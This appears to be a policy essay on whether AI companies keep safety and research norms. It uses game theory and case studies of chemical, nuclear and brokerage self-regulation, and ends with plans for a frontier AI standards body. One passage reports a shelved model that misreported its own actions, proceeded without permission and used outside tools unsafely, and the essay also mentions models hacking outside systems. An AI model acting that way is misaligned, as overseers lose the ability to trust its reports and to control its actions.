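Publishing bad safety results can also help a company. It attracts researchers who care about safety, and a frightening result may convince customers that the model is capable. A finding that chatbots destroy jobs has fewer benefits, which may explain why OpenAI's economists seem to have had more trouble publishing than its safety researchers.

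### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

Scientists sometimes have a good reason to keep a result secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks on cryptographic methods. One greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish the details safely.

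The next discoveries were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported these to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

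Security researchers usually warn whoever can fix a flaw, wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish. That routine doesn't work well here because the flaws are in the mathematics. No single company can patch them, and everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to others. Withholding the details for longer therefore seems right.

Secrecy has drawbacks, though. The companies said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check. Independent cryptographers can't confirm that the public faces no immediate threat either, although US authorities reached a similar view. A week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets by the time the companies spoke, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

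The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, opposes slowing the search for flaws in cryptographic systems but wants researchers to give defenders time to prepare before revealing anything dangerous. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. Other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries, so if the companies stopped looking, attackers could still find the flaws.

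Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies cited her argument in defence of research they want to continue. Her argument is still strong, because defenders already have replacement methods. It would be much weaker for mirror bacteria, since nobody has a ready defence against them and few other people are trying to make the bacteria.

### Which norms have lasted

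AI companies seem to have kept the rule against making up data. The accusations against Meta and OpenAI concern which results they showed and what they didn't disclose. A company that invented a model's scores would risk getting caught once customers tried the model, though customers can't check the company's claims about internal tests or unreleased models. AI companies have also kept the custom of warning defenders about security flaws, and they have a strong incentive to do so because they depend on the same cryptography as everyone else.

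AI companies have been much less consistent about reporting all their results, declaring their interests and publishing unwelcome findings. Anthropic's report on o3 shows that a company will sometimes do this voluntarily. But Meta didn't tell readers of the ranking how many versions it had tried, and OpenAI didn't let Epoch name it as the funder until o3 was about to launch.

Scientists are expected to publish enough for others to repeat their work, but the leading American companies have largely stopped doing so, at least for their best models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do better because they release their models' weights. They rarely release the training data, though, so outsiders can test the finished models but not reproduce them.

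## Whether it pays an AI company to keep a code

AI companies have mostly kept the research norms that also serve their business. A sceptic would expect that, and would also expect them to drop a norm once it becomes expensive. The sceptic's argument runs like this:

1. A company keeps a rule only if breaking it would cost more than it would gain.
2. Releasing a more capable model before anyone else is worth a great deal.
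3. Outsiders can rarely see a company break its own safety rules.
4. When they do see it, the penalty is small.
5. So AI companies will not reliably keep safety rules that cost them a lot.

The conclusion is only about reliability. A sceptic can accept that companies keep cheap rules all the time and expensive ones now and then.

A company can have an incentive to break its code even if nobody in it is unusually greedy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames a system in which companies write their own safety rules and then judge whether they have followed them. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. On this view, even founders who cared mainly about safety would have to act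 like profit-maximisers to stay competitive.

### The arithmetic of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker made the reasoning behind the first premise famous in a 1968 paper on crime. Someone is better off keeping a rule if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught.

Suppose a hypothetical company has promised two months of safety tests before each release. Skipping half the testing would let it release a model a month earlier, which is worth $500 million. There is a 30% chance that someone finds out, and the company would then lose $1 billion through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The expected loss is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, so on average the company gains $200 million by breaking its promise.

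| Case (gain from breaking the rule: $500 million) | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Expected loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | $1 billion | $300 million | Breaking the rule |
| Better detection | 60% | $1 billion | $600 million | Keeping it |
| A bigger loss | 30% | $2 billion | $600 million | Keeping it |
| Certain detection, but only a $1 million fine | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | Breaking it |

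The fine in the last row comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. That is very little to a company with $500 million at stake, so nearly all of the deterrent has to come from other consequences.

The incentive to break the rule also depends on whether the company can keep what it gained. Suppose a regulator that caught the company could make it withdraw the model, so that it lost the $500 million gain as well as the $1 billion. Breaking the rule would then gain only $50 million on average, and a detection chance of just over a third would be enough to deter the company, compared with just over a half if the regulator lacked that power.

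The formula assumes that breaches are clear, but a company often has to judge whether its rule applies at all. Holden Karnofsky helped design an Anthropic policy that called for stronger safeguards or a pause if a model became dangerous enough. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky later said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. But a company that did persuade itself to interpret a test in its own favor would have little to fear, because it would be very hard for outsiders to prove a breach.

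### Two rivals and one rule

A company's gain from breaking a rule also depends on what its competitors do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, analyses this as a game in which each company either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners to go faster.

Suppose companies A and B have both promised to run the same safety tests. The numbers in the tables below are invented. The first number in each cell is how well A does, and the second is how well B does.

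| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the rule whatever B does, and so does B. Both break it and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because A would break the rule even if it were certain that B would keep it.

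Now suppose that when only one company breaks the rule, its customers leave, so it gets 2 instead of 4.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. Suppose A thinks B will keep the rule with probability *q*. Keeping the rule then gives A 3*q* on average, and breaking it gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1, so A should keep the rule if *q* is above one half. Two companies that would both like to comply can still end up racing if each doubts that the other will comply.

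Showing each company that the other is complying is enough to keep both to the code in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever cheats.

AI companies usually talk as if they were in a stag hunt, but their statements don't show whether they are in one or in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has said that a pause would need the other leading laboratories to join and a credible way to show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Some companies have also added competitor clauses to their safety policies because they worry about rivals. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that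 it would slow down if the others did, because it would want them to slow down.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: companies trust each other, they gain a lot if everyone complies, they lose a lot if nobody does, a company that complies alone loses little, and one that cheats alone gains little. A close race makes the last two less likely, since a company can lose its lead through a small delay. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have helped by making the shared danger more vivid. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the intrusion into Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

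Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats can expect its rivals to cheat next time. Askell and colleagues think this makes cooperation easier than the tables suggest. They add that very rapid progress would weaken the effect, because a company might get so far ahead in one round that it no longer cared about the next.

### What being first is worth

Anthropic has told investors that it sees a market of about $30 trillion, a figure that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls a boast. Even a small lead in a market a fraction of that size would be valuable, because the leader can sign up customers who find it inconvenient to switch and attract scarce researchers.

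Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers have advantages too, since they can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. This fits AI fairly well, since Google published the design behind today's language models and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Leads among AI companies have also been short, so a company that releases a model a month late probably loses some sales rather than the whole market.

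A lead would be worth far more if AI soon became good enough to speed up AI research, because the company with the best model could then keep extending its lead. People who expect this feedback loop therefore have the strongest reasons both to want everyone to slow down and to avoid falling behind.

### Losses larger than a fine

The sceptic's fourth premise is true of fines but less obviously true of everything else a company could lose.

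Customers will pay for reliability, because a business can't hand its accounts to an AI agent that lies about what it has done. But customers can only punish what they notice and care about. Askell and colleagues point out that companies underinvest in safety when buyers can't judge it or when the harm falls on other people. A company that skipped testing whether its models could help someone make biological weapons might not lose a single customer, because skipping the tests wouldn't affect the customers' own work.

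**Liability** can cover harm to outsiders. American courts can make a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and a plaintiff could use a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new AI laws to leave this liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but says liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. If it caused a disaster costing several times its value, it would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

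**Investors** ask hard questions before a share sale, and American law punishes a company that misleads them in its prospectus. This rewards honesty more than restraint, since a company can satisfy the law by disclosing the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors still bought the shares, and the sale in November raised $81 billion, the most on record for an initial public offering. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he thought the stock market would make such decisions harder. Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

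**Fear of harsher law** helped to keep biotechnology companies in line in the 1970s. It should be weaker for AI companies, because in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. Each company may also prefer to free-ride on the others' restraint, because a company that holds back a model bears the whole cost, while a harsh new law would fall on its competitors too.

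Outsiders may also find out more than the sceptic assumes. Basu notes that The New York Times revealed in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff talk to journalists, so a company can't count on secrecy. But although this story could embarrass OpenAI, it came out too late to prevent the hacks.

### What founders and employees want

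The people who run and staff these companies care about things other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit to study the worst case, but say they don't find this assumption plausible. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make it true.

In 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI signed an open letter asking for government support for an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recounts. Such people are hard to replace, so their employers have reason to listen. Amodei (2026) describes using this leverage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested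 in the practice once a few recruits have done so, and he calls the result a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own account. Mowshowitz worries that some recruits cite the practice mainly because Anthropic likes to hear it.

Good motives don't guarantee restraint either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives an example. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then seem to them to make a good outcome less likely, even though they believe going ahead carries a 20% chance of disaster. If each company's leaders think they are the careful ones, they could all race while believing they are doing the right thing. The sceptic's first premise would then be false,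 because profit would not be driving the decision, but the conclusion would still hold.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Rivals who would both benefit from restraint could sign an agreement, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output much as they treat price-fixing. A joint promise not to release better models before the summer could look like such a deal. The government can bring criminal charges for the worst violations, and private plaintiffs can claim triple damages.

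A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Companies that are allowed to coordinate to slow down a dangerous product might also coordinate to slow down a safety feature or keep out a cheaper rival.

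A company can still legally delay its own model, and companies can lobby together for a law that slows everyone. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research where it complies with antitrust law. They also point out that companies could all maintain a minimum standard of safety while competing on everything else. Courts would probably accept an agreement about testing more readily than one about release dates.

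AI companies want more room than this and have asked for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption would help whichever companies were ahead when the slowdown began. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the exemption to talks about safety and having officials supervise them.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

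OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for an agreement. These decisions are the best recent evidence against the sceptic.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

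OpenAI gave up a finished product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is more than most safety promises have required, but the decision probably cost it less than it seems. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. It therefore already had new models to sell, and it expected its next ones to be more capable than the one it cancelled.

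Releasing the model would also have been risky for the business. Users would almost certainly have soon noticed that the agent misreported its work and exceeded its instructions. After a summer of hacking incidents, another one could have driven customers away from OpenAI and made regulation more likely. The company was also trying to raise money, and it signed the White House accord the next day. Jain may well have given the real reasons for the decision, but a company that cared only about profit might have made the same one.

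### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a way of avoiding a bad product, because the model did not exist yet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

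Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At a hypothetical $500 million a month, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $700 million. The true cost could be lower because the company's researchers are still working and may have better methods by the time training starts.

Anthropic may have had other motives. Karpf noted in September that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and a leader has the most to gain if everyone slows down. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Outsiders can't yet rule that out, although it would be odd to move so many staff for show. A third commenter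 argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any restraint.

Anthropic's delay of one training run probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) explains that the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible,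 so it is not a neutral judge of partial measures, but even several times its estimate would be a short delay.

A second promise may achieve more. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls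 the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

These estimates measure how much the public gains, but the sceptic's argument is about how much a company will give up. Anthropic could have given up a lot for a few days of extra safety. The bigger problem with the delay as evidence is that Anthropic chose the standard and the timing when it was ahead and had just raised $81 billion. OpenAI also made its decision when it had new models to sell. A company that keeps a code has to follow a rule it wrote earlier, even when it is behind.

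Anthropic may face a test closer to that in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then, and a competitor could have released a better model in the meantime.

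## When companies police one another: chemicals, nuclear power, brokers and the plan for AI

A company may be willing to follow a safety rule if its rivals do too, but it needs a way to check that they do. Some industries have tried to solve this problem by setting up a joint body that writes rules for member companies and monitors whether they follow them. This is called industry self-regulation, and it can work with or without government supervision. It differs from professional self-regulation because the members are competing companies, so the people who write and enforce a rule may gain or lose business from it.

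Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a body of this kind for frontier AI. Three older American schemes, for chemical makers, nuclear power plants and stockbrokers, give some idea of what to expect. The schemes differ in whether firms must join, who inspects them, what happens to offenders and which outside authority backs the scheme.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the whole chemical industry faced the threat of tougher laws. Canada's chemical trade association responded the next year with a programme called Responsible Care, which its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1988.

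The American association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members endorsed a set of principles and worked towards six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. But a firm could stay outside the association and still sell chemicals, and members assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had apparently never done so.

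King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the figures on toxic releases that American plants must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Because pollution was falling across the industry, they compared members with non-members. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and measured them against an estimate of what a typical plant of the same size and type would release. By this measure, members were dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly after the programme started.

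This could simply reflect the sort of firm that joined. A large company with a famous name and a pollution problem had more to gain from the Responsible Care logo than a small, clean one. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) corrected statistically for this self-selection, using data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

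It is not clear why a code would make pollution worse. Perhaps some firms relaxed once they had the logo. Any correction for self-selection also rests on assumptions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. But two studies using different methods did not find the improvement the code was supposed to bring.

The same two economists got a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The results probably differ because the codes spread good methods and firms used the ones that also protected themselves. An explosion can wreck a company's own plant and kill its own workers, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

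An AI code might follow the same pattern, with developers quicker to guard their model weights than to accept a rule that mainly benefits outsiders.

The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, began requiring independent certification of its members' management systems in the mid-2000s. All three studies use earlier data, so they are evidence about the code when nobody inspected members' compliance.

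### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise one another's standards. Rees (1994) tells INPO's story in *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' situation after the accident, when another one at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

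About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other operators, who know from their own work what a well-run control room looks like. The team spends around two weeks watching and interviewing staff and checking maintenance, and INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the scores, but INPO shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses he is endangering. Rees thinks much of INPO's power to enforce its standards came from this embarrassment.

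No law makes operators join INPO, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires them to carry a large amount of property insurance. The industry's own mutual insurer provides most of it, insures only INPO members and considers their INPO scores when setting premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble staying in business.

The NRC can fine an operator or shut down a reactor, and Rees calls it the "gorilla in the closet". At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from other companies worked much better once the NRC had used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment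 of its recovery plan, and the company's top two executives soon left.

American reactors became far more reliable in INPO's first decade. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so unlike with Responsible Care, there were no non-members to compare them with.

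The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

INPO's secrecy makes such failures harder for outsiders to spot. An anti-nuclear group linked to Public Citizen sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. INPO argued that plant staff would be less candid if their words might become public. That is plausible, but the public then has to trust the industry's inspectors and cannot read what they found.

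Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In the 1980s, most of them were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one utility could inspect another's plant without either utility losing customers. OpenAI would be much less willing to let an Anthropic engineer spend two weeks watching its researchers.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokerage firms, which buy and sell securities for customers. It is a private self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it to write rules for member firms and discipline them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. Bloomberg's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) says the SEC "essentially farms out oversight to Finra".

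A brokerage that deals with the public has to join FINRA, whose examiners can demand its records. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel a brokerage, and expulsion ends its business with the public. In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to then, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers, partly for giving them false information and for outages that locked them out of their accounts.

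A member can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules. Without these checks, a broker might use the rulebook to push out a competitor. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably could not hold such power unless a government agency had the final word.

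FINRA has still missed some of the largest frauds in its industry. The financier Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that was a FINRA member. A review FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned its predecessor about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's examiners also visited the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, once a senior figure in FINRA's predecessor, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no power to regulate. The SEC had the power to stop him but also failed to, despite years of detailed warnings from an outside analyst.

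FINRA therefore has all the formal powers that Responsible Care lacked. These powers work reasonably well against ordinary misconduct, but less well when examiners don't follow up a warning or when the wrongdoing happens just outside their jurisdiction.

### Three chief executives and three regulators

In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that they largely agreed on independent testing before release but disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

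Dario Amodei wants the government to have that role. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

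Amodei had previously asked mainly for transparency laws, because he thought rules written too early would target the wrong risks. He still wants to limit the agency to the four dangers and to have safeguards against political favouritism. He would also accept private testers if the government authorised and inspected them.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, evaluators could not block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two companies. Sam Altman has also proposed a forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States would lead the forum, which would certify countries as well as companies. Those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

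In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly pay for. The body would set benchmarks, and any AI model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", whether it came from the United States or China and whether or not its weights were public. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the threshold would be exempt.

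In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter. Eventually the body would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them. Once the process had proved reliable, developers would have to pass it to release a frontier model in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

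Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold most of the board's seats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year. In June, the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most capable models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

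### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks, the federal government seemed likely to adopt something close to Hassabis's plan. Claims Journal reported in July that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's version. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

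Reports differ somewhat on why. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, puts more weight on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg also advised Trump against a standards body. These accounts are compatible, since objections from two powerful businessmen would have strengthened the order's opponents in the White House.

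李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. The three had already been talking. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their discussions began before 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September.

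On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### What the Standards Authority would do

According to 李, the plan gives the authority four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, determine how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made, and certify independent auditors. The third job could be especially useful because many of those commitments are too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

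In September the working group still had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests some. Some members doubted that the office had the resources for the job. The group had not settled the membership rules either, and nobody had said what the authority could do to a company that broke its standards.

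Judging by the names discussed for its leadership, the companies want the body to look independent and to have allies in both parties. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a Republican former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

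Amodei may still want an agency, even though Anthropic is taking part in this plan. His November essay sets out principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz says include required risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic may see the Standards Authority as a substitute until Congress acts, but a company that never wanted an agency could use it to argue that Congress needn't act.

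### Expertise, speed and independence from the president

The best practical argument for an industry body is that most of the people who understand the models work in the industry. Hassabis thinks only substantial industry funding could attract top researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy have doubts about his plan, but they agree in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that expertise in the models has increasingly moved into private companies. Nguyen and Tabassi held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, so they know which skills agencies find hard to hire.

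Speed is another advantage. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI can change beyond recognition. A private body could replace an outdated test in weeks, whereas a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and defend the result in court. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Hassabis's framework "excellent" and said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

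The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argues for a private standard-setter on different grounds. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president control over almost every federal agency. Gadinis (2026) wrote *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* just after Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis concludes from the ruling that any new AI regulator would answer to the White House. A president who could dismiss the regulator could also use it to favour one company or punish another.

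Gadinis takes accounting as the model. In 1973, professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and it operated like a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001, a board replaced it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments to the board, but not over its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

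This is a good answer to the worry about political control, but it doesn't really support the plan of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accountants' club became independent because it wanted something from the SEC, and governments then made its standards compulsory. Nobody is putting similar pressure on the AI companies.

### Capture, rivals outside and nobody who must join

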